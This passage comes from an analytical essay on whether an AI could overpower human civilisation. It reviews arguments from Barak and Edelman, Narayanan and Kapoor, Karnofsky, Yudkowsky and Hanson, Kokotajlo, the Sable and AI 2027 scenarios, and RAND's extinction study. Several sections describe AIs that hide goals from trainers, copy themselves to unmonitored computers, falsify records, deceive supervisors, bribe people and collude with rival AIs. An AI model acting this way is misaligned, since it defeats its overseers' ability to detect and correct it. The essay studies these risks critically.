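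However, copies can work together in better ways than voting. They can divide a task, and they can often test an answer instead of debating it, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Human errors are also correlated. Officials in one government read the same intelligence reports, and if most people come to consult the same few AI models, they will share those models' mistakes too. A civilisation keeps Condorcet's advantage only if its members keep learning from different sources.

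### How far ahead anyone can see

Intelligence is of limited help with some problems because nobody can predict how they will turn out. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Computer simulations of the weather, for example, predict it well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

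Exponential growth makes it very expensive to see further ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an initial error of *e* becomes *e* × 2ᵗ after *t* days. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit *E*, which happens after

*T* = log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000, which adds log₂(1,000), or about ten days, to *T*. Measuring them a million times more precisely adds only about twenty days.

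*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simpler case. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces. Quantum physics also rules out perfect measurement, so no amount of thought could remove the limit.

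The same may be true of people. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, though they say scientists have not settled how much it matters for the brain as a whole. If they are right, even a superintelligence would struggle to control somebody precisely over the long term. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of story this undermines, in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone with the next person, starting a chain of events that no human could follow. To plan this, the AI would have to predict many people's reactions in succession, and its errors would grow at every step.

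The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same physics. It infers that there is no risk of a runaway AI, because any growing intelligence must at some point stop improving its predictions. But a limit on prediction doesn't show how close humans already are to it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if unpredictable systems made planning useless, humans couldn't plan either, yet they do it all the time by finding the parts of the world that are regular. The argument therefore depends on whether humans have already found most of the useful regularities, and anyone who says so must explain why they still expect science to make progress.

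A planner can also work around what it can't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader observed that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A reader of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* thought that a capable agent would mostly avoid situations that only a genius could handle. For example, an attacker who can't predict a general's orders may be able to block them all by cutting the line that carries them.

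An AI also only needs to predict better than its opponents. If one navy can forecast storms 12 days ahead and its opponent only ten, the first can sail at times when the second dares not, even though neither can see a month ahead. But errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, which suggests that such advantages will usually be modest. To double the length of its forecast by measurement alone, an AI would need enormously better instruments, and at the start its opponents would own most of the satellites and weather stations.

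### People with AI tools against an AI that plans

Barak and Edelman use the limits of prediction in a more elaborate argument about who would win a contest for control. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI far better than any human in many fields, and that it may have long-term goals. By this they mean goals that need as much planning as taking over the world would, such as founding companies to raise money, winning elections in several countries and building secret laboratories. Designing a bridge and writing a program count as short-term goals, because people can judge the finished product on its own merits.

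An AI with long-term goals would face people equipped with short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Humanity would lose control only if the second firm could reliably beat the first. They argue that the danger therefore depends on a further assumption, that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful in several key domains, and they give six reasons to doubt it.

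The most important reason is that superior thinking helps less as plans get longer. A plan that runs for years depends on the choices of many people, and far enough ahead, a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. An AI chief executive might favour a strategy for reasons as complicated as those behind a queen sacrifice in chess. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years before it could tell whether the strategy was working. By contrast, an AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors can understand the reason and check the result.

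To support this, they cite Swedish army test scores for men who later entered various professions. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. If leading a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

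Their remaining reasons concern how developers build AI:

- Researchers may be able to extract parts of a long-term system that are just as powerful but have only short-term goals. People can also often check a solution that they couldn't have found, as students do when they learn quantum mechanics.
- An AI's performance may depend on how much data and computing power went into it, so that it can't improve without limit by rewriting its own software.
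- In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, long tasks give little to learn from. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that tries at random will complete 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts.
- Developers will therefore train powerful systems on short-term objectives. Barak and Edelman expect such systems to acquire most of their abilities in training, since a worker reads about two million tokens (fragments of words) a year and a future model might train on a trillion.
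- A system trained in this way will not reliably develop a long-term goal unless pursuing that goal helps with the short-term task. A program rewarded separately for each piece of software has no reason to write a faulty test today so that it can score better tomorrow.

Barak and Edelman wrote before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train language models for longer tasks, so their point about long tasks is more dated than their others. Their comparison between people with AI and AI alone does not depend on that point.

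Readers disputed nearly every step of the argument. One objected that chaos theory applies to systems that stay within bounds, as the weather does, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time. An AI might not know what the world will look like in ten years and still know that it will be better off with more money and better machines. Barak replied that simple rules capture this predictable part of the future well, and that noise tends to throw off complicated ones. If he is right, humans can follow the simple rules too. But whoever is best at inventing will gain the most from a simple rule such as "invent better technology", and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to be very good at inventing.

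The Swedish figures are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. In the same table, chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in those with at least 250. Readers also pointed to research that links chief executives' ability to the size of their firms, although the effect is not large, and to evidence that some executives consistently do better than others. Tests of this kind measure only part of what makes a leader effective, and the sample doesn't include anyone who thinks a hundred times faster than other executives.

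Another objection was that an AI with no advantage at long plans would make short ones. It could use its engineering skill to break into computers, spread copies of itself and gain access to dangerous technology, all tasks of the kind at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. A commenter on their blog post added that the AI needs to find only one strategy that humans can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. This is a reasonable complaint about the post's title, which sounds more certain than the post itself. The complaint is weaker if a failed attempt would alert people, because they may then defend themselves before the AI can try another strategy.

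Readers who studied AI risk worried most about where long-term goals come from. One suggested that a system which had somehow acquired a long-term goal would behave well in training so that its developers did not change it, and training would then fail to remove the goal. The reader put the chance of this becoming a serious problem that simple fixes don't solve at about 25%. Edelman answered that the takeover scenario needs this to happen very consistently, because otherwise people would still have plenty of trustworthy AI. The reader agreed that inconsistency would make things much better, but pointed out that people might struggle to tell the deceptive systems from the honest ones.

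That exchange matters a great deal for the civilisation bar, because a defender with ten honest AI systems and one deceptive one is well equipped if he knows which is which, but may hesitate to use any of them for important work if he doesn't. Another reader raised a separate problem with short-term tools, asking how a human team would tell its AI precisely what counts as preventing an attack. Barak answered that security researchers already list and score the weaknesses that hackers exploit, so the task is clearer than most. He expected attackers and defenders to keep searching for the same flaws, with AI helping both. The reader conceded that hacking was a poor example, but thought that few other defences would be as easy to check, and gave protection against biological attack as a harder case.

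### Power rather than intelligence

Barak and Edelman treat the AI's intelligence as an advantage that matters less over long periods. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop comparing intelligence at all. They think no single scale can measure it across species or machines, and that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but only modern people can alter the planet's climate. On this view, technology and knowledge made humans powerful, and AI is another technology that adds to their power.

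Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI would not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with the help of AI. Machines have a clear advantage in speed, which is why a human partner can add little to a chess program. But few important tasks require such speed, and where they do, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that human performance is already close to the irreducible error, the part that no reasoning can remove. They offer election forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests as testable cases.

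Their distinction also matters for defence, because if a very capable AI becomes dangerous only when it acquires power, people can try to prevent that step instead of relying on the AI to have good intentions. An AI that reasons brilliantly has little power if it can't transfer money or change a password. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring its behaviour, and fitting automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange.

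*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the claim about people acting with AI is true by definition, because if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people who use it, AI can never overtake them. But AI systems also use tools, and could employ both people and other AI systems. The reply points out that powerful leaders are seldom the cleverest people in their countries but hire physicists who are, and that an AI could do the same if it had the money.

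The criticism of the definition is right, but the comparison is still useful because anyone who wants to defeat civilisation has to defeat people who have AI. The definition doesn't specify how good their AI is or whether it obeys them, so it covers both well-armed defenders and nearly helpless ones. If a company's most capable system turned against it, for example, the company would have to fight back with weaker systems, or with other copies of a model it no longer trusted.

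The claim about irreducible error has been disputed just as strongly. AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to expect the limit to be exactly where humans are. Forecasting has improved since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it systematically. He later identified "superforecasters", people who consistently predict better than others, and forecasting websites then found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Someone who had placed the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980 would have been wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting protein shapes. By its figures, human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and it argues that a lack of speed had not been holding people back.

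In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to AI Futures Project that they had never meant irreducible error was a fixed number. Better polls make elections easier to forecast, and AI can help produce better data and better training for human forecasters, which would improve both human and AI forecasts. They argued that huge amounts of computation don't help in forecasting an election as they do in chess, so a well-trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly all the information there is.

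This makes the claim more reasonable and narrower. It is plausible for elections, where both sides see the same polls, but it failed badly for protein structure. Nobody knows in advance which kind of problem an AI would have to solve to take over. Designing a new weapon may be more like the protein problem, while predicting how a parliament will react to an attack may be more like forecasting an election.

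The emphasis on power holds up better against these objections. In the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A cleverer program still needs somebody to connect it to a bank account or a factory, unless it can break in or trick someone. But they left military AI out of their discussion of competitive races to deploy AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large gap when assessing the risk of a takeover, because armed forces may be the most tempted to give AI power quickly.

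### Whether people's strategic ability rises with AI

In the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the reader who pointed out that AI also makes people better strategists suggested a possible way to avoid the danger from strategically superhuman agents. People could try to keep their own strategic ability permanently ahead of any AI agent's.

The proposal's author agreed that this was possible in principle and gave the example of crowdfunding, which had let people cooperate in ways they couldn't before. But it was not the author's main hope, because an AI could use such inventions too, for instance by raising money through crowdfunding. This is called strategy-stealing. The exceptions would be improvements to people themselves, such as devices that connect brains to computers or the genetic enhancement of children, which an AI could not adopt.

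People and AI agents can copy each other. If an agent finds a better way to plan, people who observe it can build the method into their own tools. Another reader expected the first strategic agents to have only a limited advantage because their opponents would already be using many other AI capabilities. But the reader still thought a system with better strategy than humans and $10 billion to spend could do considerable damage. On this view, the first such agents might pose a serious threat well before they could defeat everyone.

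Whether people can keep up with a hostile AI could depend on how fast they adopt new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about what people can do with AI is in tension with their view of how technology spreads. They expect most organisations to take decades to make full use of AI, as factories did with electricity, whose benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. A hostile AI could use its own abilities without this delay. But slow adoption would also limit what it could seize from within, because some organisations would not yet have handed their operations to AI.

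AI Futures Project thinks these averages are misleading, because the fastest adopters matter most. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and it expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to use new systems quickly. That would strengthen the people most likely to fight a hostile AI, but it would also give AI systems more access to laboratories, ministries and weapons. A country's defence also depends partly on water companies, small banks and local hospitals, which may adopt new tools late and which an attacker can target first.

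## Models and scenarios of a takeover

Several writers have described in detail how an AI might overcome everybody else, some with equations and some with stories. A detailed account has to state what the AI can do at each stage and how people respond, so readers can see whether a given step requires the AI to beat experts, an institution or the whole of a resisting civilisation. These accounts can't show what would happen, because nobody has seen such a contest and the writers chose the starting conditions.

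### Numbers in place of brilliance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks an AI would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its makers could afterwards use the same hardware to run an enormous number of copies. The number that could work for a year is

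*N* = *C* / (*r* × *Y*),

where *C* is the number of calculations used in training, *r* is the number of calculations per second needed to run one copy, and *Y* is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. He took *C* to be 10³⁰ and *r* to be 10¹⁴, which gives

*N* = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸,

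or roughly 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

Training runs so far have been much smaller. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of the training compute for two large models released in the summer of 2025, though it labels both estimates speculative. The table combines these estimates with Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a model.

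| Training run | Calculations used | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10³⁰ | about 320 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 160,000 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 21,000 |

By this measure, the company that trained Grok 4 could have run enough copies to staff a large corporation but not a country. However, a developer can also rent hardware beyond what it used for training, so its budget matters more than the size of its training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in training and rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025. A copy that needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second would use a quarter of a chip and cost about 50 cents an hour, or $4,400 a year. A million copies would cost $4.4 billion a year, which a large technology company could afford, while 300 million would cost about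 $1.3 trillion.

Karnofsky may even have overestimated what it takes to run each copy. Epoch AI's table includes an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses 22 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) at a time. A model does about two calculations per active parameter for each token, so at 10¹⁴ calculations per second the Alibaba model could produce more than 2,000 tokens a second. In practice, models use chips less efficiently when generating text than during training, and the largest models need more computing power. Still, hardware costs are not a strong reason to doubt that somebody could run millions of copies.

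The premise that each copy can replace a remote worker is more doubtful. Current systems cannot do this, although the length of the tasks they can finish alone has been growing quickly. A million copies with correlated errors would also be much less useful for judgment than a million different people, even if they were just as useful for writing code.

However many copies there were, their owners could switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs could bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They might also falsify a company's records, so that its managers thought the machines were doing useful work when they were doing something else. Either way, the AIs would gain what he calls a headquarters, where they could make money, recruit more people and develop weapons. If people deliberately ran only a few AIs, he thinks one escaped copy could be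 even more dangerous, because it would find plenty of idle hardware and little competition for it.

Criminals already do some of this on a small scale, so in the early steps the AIs need only get past banks, landlords and security teams one at a time. It would be much harder to defend a headquarters against a government that had found it. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could by then have enough weapons and human allies to inflict serious losses on an attacker, as many small countries could. But treaties and neighbours who don't want a war also protect small countries, and an AI hiding in rented buildings would have neither protection.

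Karnofsky considers the objection that other companies and governments would have AI too, and replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with one another against humans. He assumes at the outset that people somehow keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. Copies of one model might well coordinate, since they start with the same goals. Assuming that systems from rival companies would join them is a much bigger step, and it removes most of the defence, because people would then have to fight without trustworthy AI. Karnofsky has therefore shown that a united population of AIs would threaten civilisation, which is a weaker claim than saying one AI could defeat a world that contains many others.

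The number of separate parties may still be small. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. Ten parties can agree far more easily than ten million. But they can also betray one another, and a few honest systems among them would give humans powerful allies.

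### Whether one project can outgrow the world

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single project could become powerful enough by itself. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would at some point improve very suddenly, perhaps within weeks or even hours, inside one project while the rest of the world stayed much the same. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a slight change in the arrangement of the uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

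Hanson thought that growth almost never stays in one place. Most innovation consists of many small improvements made by many people, and whoever makes an improvement usually sells it or sees others copy it. Human economies began growing much faster with farming, and again with industry. Britain industrialised first and gained much power, but other countries bought or copied its machines, and it never came close to outproducing the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected AI to follow this pattern, with many firms trading tools and knowledge.

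Yudkowsky replied that AI projects might have little to trade. A component that works in one mind may be useless in a mind with a different design, whereas a steam engine can pump water out of anybody's mine. He also thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans showed how much a fairly small change in brain design could achieve without trade with other species.

Developments since then have mostly favoured Hanson on this point. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, notes that Yudkowsky and others originally expected AI to be closer to a program written by hand, which could rewrite itself quickly. Today's large language models need long and expensive training, so Pimpale expects them to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing at once. But an AI might discover a faster method than the one developers use now, and Yudkowsky's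 argument would then apply again.

A short calculation shows how much growth the disagreement is about. Suppose that a project starts with output *A* and grows at a continuous rate *g*₁, while the world has output *W* and grows at *g*₂. They draw level when

*A* e^(*g*₁*t*) = *W* e^(*g*₂*t*),

which gives

*t* = ln(*W*/*A*) / (*g*₁ − *g*₂).

A project that starts with 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year would catch up with a world growing by 3% a year in about three years. Here *W*/*A* is 1,000, *g*₁ is ln 10 (about 2.30) and *g*₂ is ln 1.03 (about 0.03), so the time in years is ln 1,000 divided by *g*₁ − *g*₂, or 6.91/2.27.

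| Project's growth each year | Starting at 0.1% of world output | Starting at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.4 years | 17.3 years |
| Threefold | 6.5 years | 10.8 years |
| Tenfold | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |

The time a project needs depends on the logarithm of its starting size, so a project a hundred times smaller needs only about two more years at tenfold growth. The difference between the project's growth rate and the rest of the world's matters far more. If the project's inventions spread and the rest of the world starts growing fivefold a year, the project needs ten years instead of three, even though its own growth hasn't slowed.

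A project probably could not sustain tenfold annual growth without trading. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so 0.1% of it is over $100 billion. A project of that size needs chips, electricity and buildings, which other people make. Investors could pay for these for a while, but after two years of such growth the project would be spending more than $10 trillion a year, more than any group of investors could keep supplying.

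A project that sold its services would earn money, but its customers would become more productive too, and governments would notice. They could tax the project, nationalise it or force it to share its technology. The project might limit the spread of its ideas by letting customers use an AI without seeing how it works, just as search engines keep their methods hidden. Customers would still keep part of the gain, since otherwise they wouldn't buy.

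Yudkowsky argued that the project might not need customers. An AI that improved its own software could get more thinking out of the same chips, and if it then invented machines that build copies of themselves from raw materials, it could expand without suppliers. This would make rapid isolated growth possible, but it depends on technology that nobody has. Even a thousandfold improvement in software would not by itself produce tanks or power stations. The AI could also steal computers and money instead of earning them, but its victims would have reason to resist, and the formula would no longer describe what it was doing.

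An AI may not need to match world output to take over. Small forces have conquered much larger and richer societies. A reader of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested treating half of world output as an upper limit on what an AI would need, since it could then probably win by military force alone. How far below that limit an AI could succeed depends on its strategy and weapons, which can't be inferred from growth rates. The formula is most useful for challenging the claim that a small project could overtake everyone just by being very productive, because it shows how fast and for how long the project would have to grow.

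### How long a lead lasts

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project might not have to outgrow the world if it could keep a modest technological lead. He was discussing a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them, as the Germany of 1939 might have conquered the armies of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should be enough. Technology companies sometimes have leads of that length, and a company might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries while using everyone else's.

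Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in the *Review*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, even if every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same. In practice most ideas are public. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks.

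Faster progress alone does not help the leader. If everyone progresses *s* times faster than in the industrial era, then by Kokotajlo's estimate the leader needs to be 30/*s* years ahead. But a lead that rivals would have needed *L* years to close at the old pace now takes them only *L*/*s* years. So whatever the value of *s*, the leader still needs ideas worth 30 years of progress at the old pace.

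Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score for each language model, gives some idea of how long real leads last. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

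The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, which makes developers' leads sound shorter than they were. Epoch AI counted every change of leading model, even when a company replaced its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, but the company led for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, even one too small to be statistically significant. The index covers only models that somebody has been able to test, so it can miss a more capable system that a company keeps for its own use.

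Leads between countries have been longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This second gap matters for defence because it suggests how soon governments, companies and hobbyists might be able to run something close to the leading system on their own machines.

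Whether these leads approach Kokotajlo's 30 years depends on how fast AI is already progressing. If it progresses ten times faster than industrial technology did, an American lead of seven months equals about six years of industrial progress, a fifth of what he estimates is needed. AI would have to progress about fifty times faster for seven months to be enough, and over two hundred times faster for seven weeks. The 30-year figure is a rough judgment about history, and a lead in language models is not the same as a lead in submarines or missile defence. The comparison does not rule out a decisive lead, but nothing in the present pattern of leads points to one.

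Kokotajlo still thinks that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if, for instance, 30% of strategically important research happened inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Spying and leaks might also not speed up as much as research does, which would help a company keep its secrets. He reports that Paul Christiano, who doubted that companies could pull so far ahead, accepted that a major country might do so and win a war easily. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictures a company's AI taking over the company, which then takes over the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it.

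In that case the AI would need to beat one institution after another from the inside, and its lead over rival developers would matter less than its lead over the people supervising it. We can infer very little about the second lead from the median of seven weeks. A company's newest system could be far better than its managers at office politics while being only slightly better than a competitor's system. The competitor could in principle help the managers, but only if they suspected a problem and were willing to let a rival's AI look for it.

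### Two scenarios step by step

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story about an AI called Sable. A fictional company trains Sable to work on hard problems, and it develops goals that the company never intended. It hides these goals and copies itself to unmonitored computers, where it makes money, recruits and deceives people, and hinders rival AI projects. For much of the story it isn't overwhelmingly clever. It puts off building a smarter successor because it can't yet ensure that the successor would share its goals. It then causes a global epidemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment and labour, and they hand over ever more computing power and machinery. Sable uses these to become superintelligent, and humanity dies as it puts the planet to other uses.

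The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in the same year. In this scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, speeds up its research by using each generation of AI to help build the next. A Chinese competitor steals one of the models and follows a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system has been working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee slows down, replaces the system with one it can monitor better, and people remain in control. In the other, the committee continues because it fears China. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. As Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* summarises this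 ending, superintelligent systems marginalise people, decide that people are an inconvenience and exterminate them.

| Stage | Sable's story | *AI 2027*, race ending | Bar the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming capable | One long training effort produces a system with hidden goals | Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next | Expert bar, in many fields |
| Getting free of its makers | It copies itself to unwatched computers | It stays in the company and deceives its supervisors | Institution bar |
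| Gaining resources | It earns or steals money and uses human helpers | Governments give it factories, robots and military work | Institution bar, many times over |
| Dealing with other AIs | It hinders their development | It strikes a deal with its main rival | Civilisation bar, in part |
| Ending human resistance | People come to depend on it, and machines then replace them | It controls a robot economy before it attacks | Civilisation bar |

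Neither AI ever faces a united world that knows what is happening and still has its resources. Sable relies on secrecy. In the race ending, people willingly give the AI power because they believe that it serves them and that China will win if they stop. By the time anyone might resist, the machines already do most of the work. In both stories, the AI therefore lowers the bar for beating civilisation by first winning a long series of victories over separate institutions. Speed matters a great deal, because each additional month gives somebody another chance to notice.

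Secrecy also prevents an AI from using its capabilities as threats. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats because everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which stop working once an opponent discovers them. Usually only states can hold public capabilities, so an AI without a state has to rely mostly on covert ones, and it gains nothing from those until it strikes.

Pimpale also holds that a decisive advantage must overcome nuclear deterrence, either by preventing retaliation or by making it harmless to the attacker. In the race ending, the AI does this through its bargain with the Chinese system, after both countries have come to depend on their AIs. In Sable's story, nobody knows whom to retaliate against. Deterrence was designed for states, and may work badly against an attacker that is spread over many countries and has no capital to bomb. But until the AI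 has machines to maintain its data centres and power lines, it remains vulnerable to a nuclear war, which could destroy them.

A long story can seem more likely than it is, because each step sounds plausible by itself. If an AI must complete five steps and has an 80% chance at each, it completes all five only about a third of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such criticism by saying their story is one of many possible routes. They compare the AI to a strong chess program, which we can expect to beat us even though we can't predict its moves. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would work about 65% of the time.

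Real routes to a takeover are unlikely to be independent. Many require the AI to go unnoticed for months or to win over people with access to important systems, so a defence that stops one may stop several. A failed attempt would also make people more alert. The chess comparison also assumes that the AI is already far stronger in the contest as a whole, which is what the scenario is supposed to make believable. The stories do show that if the world's responses stay weak and uncoordinated throughout, a takeover needs no single step as hard as beating everyone at once.

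*AI 2027* is more informative on this point because it has two endings. The same system, with the same abilities, wins in one and loses in the other, depending on what a committee decides after seeing a warning. So in this scenario, the AI is not powerful enough at that point to win no matter what people do. Sable's makers never get such a clear chance to stop it, and readers who think companies would catch the AI earlier will find Sable's story less convincing.

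### RAND's search for a way to cause extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

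The RAND team examined three threats. By Vermeer's account, it analysed what each kind of attack would require and what would stop it, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work wargames and simulations.

- Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the debris that followed the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.
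- Engineered disease might be able to cause extinction, and the researchers could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
- Deliberate heating of the planet was the clearest threat. Ordinary climate change would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for centuries. The report calls this a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, although the authors were unsure what part AI would play in it.

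The team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control important physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain its machines had died. Vermeer thinks somebody might plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, and recommends safety research and measures that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons and monitoring disease better.

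If an AI killed most people today, it would soon stop working, because power stations and data centres would fail without human maintainers. In both scenarios, the AI therefore obtains a workforce of machines before it acts. This makes the scenarios more consistent with RAND's findings than their conclusions suggest, but it also makes them depend on rapid progress in robotics and on people continuing to build and install the robots.

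RAND's study is less informative about domination. Conquerors rarely kill everybody in a country, because most people stop fighting long before that. The Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombs had killed roughly a thousand in Rotterdam and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. An AI that could frighten or disarm governments might gain control with relatively few deaths, and could then take its time deciding what to do with the survivors. Extinction is therefore the wrong test for whether an AI could defeat civilisation, since communities could survive in remote places without being able to resist.

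An AI could do enormous damage without meeting RAND's standard of extinction. The report treats the nuclear scenario as survivable for the species, though Vermeer himself calls it cataclysmic. The report adds that an attacker could combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Its analysis of one threat at a time may therefore understate even the risk of extinction.

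The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) appeared after former and current employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. It says the study's researchers could not rule out extinction threats but thought they "probably should be" ruled out. That is stronger than the study's findings on disease and planetary heating. The column also quotes Vermeer's more recent view that predictions of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

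His criticism applies well to the later stages of both scenarios, where the AI invents new technology and people can no longer respond. But RAND's reassuring findings also rest on the assumption that an AI would use one of the three methods the team examined. Pimpale gives a reason to think this is a sensible place to start, which is that an early superintelligence would probably develop technologies people can already foresee before stranger ones, because they are easier. People can sometimes foresee a technology decades early, as H. G. Wells did when he described atomic bombs in a novel about 30 years before anyone built one. Defenders can therefore prepare for many of the first dangerous technologies, though Pimpale includes "unknown unknowns" among the routes to a decisive advantage.

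## Games between one player and many

Nobody can rehearse a takeover, but single players have often played against groups at chess or Go, where both sides know the rules and nobody disputes the result. In each of the three best-known matches, the single player was among the strongest in the world.

| Match | Group | How the group chose its moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov against the World, chess, June to October 1999 | More than 50,000 people | Online vote, with four young advisers | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
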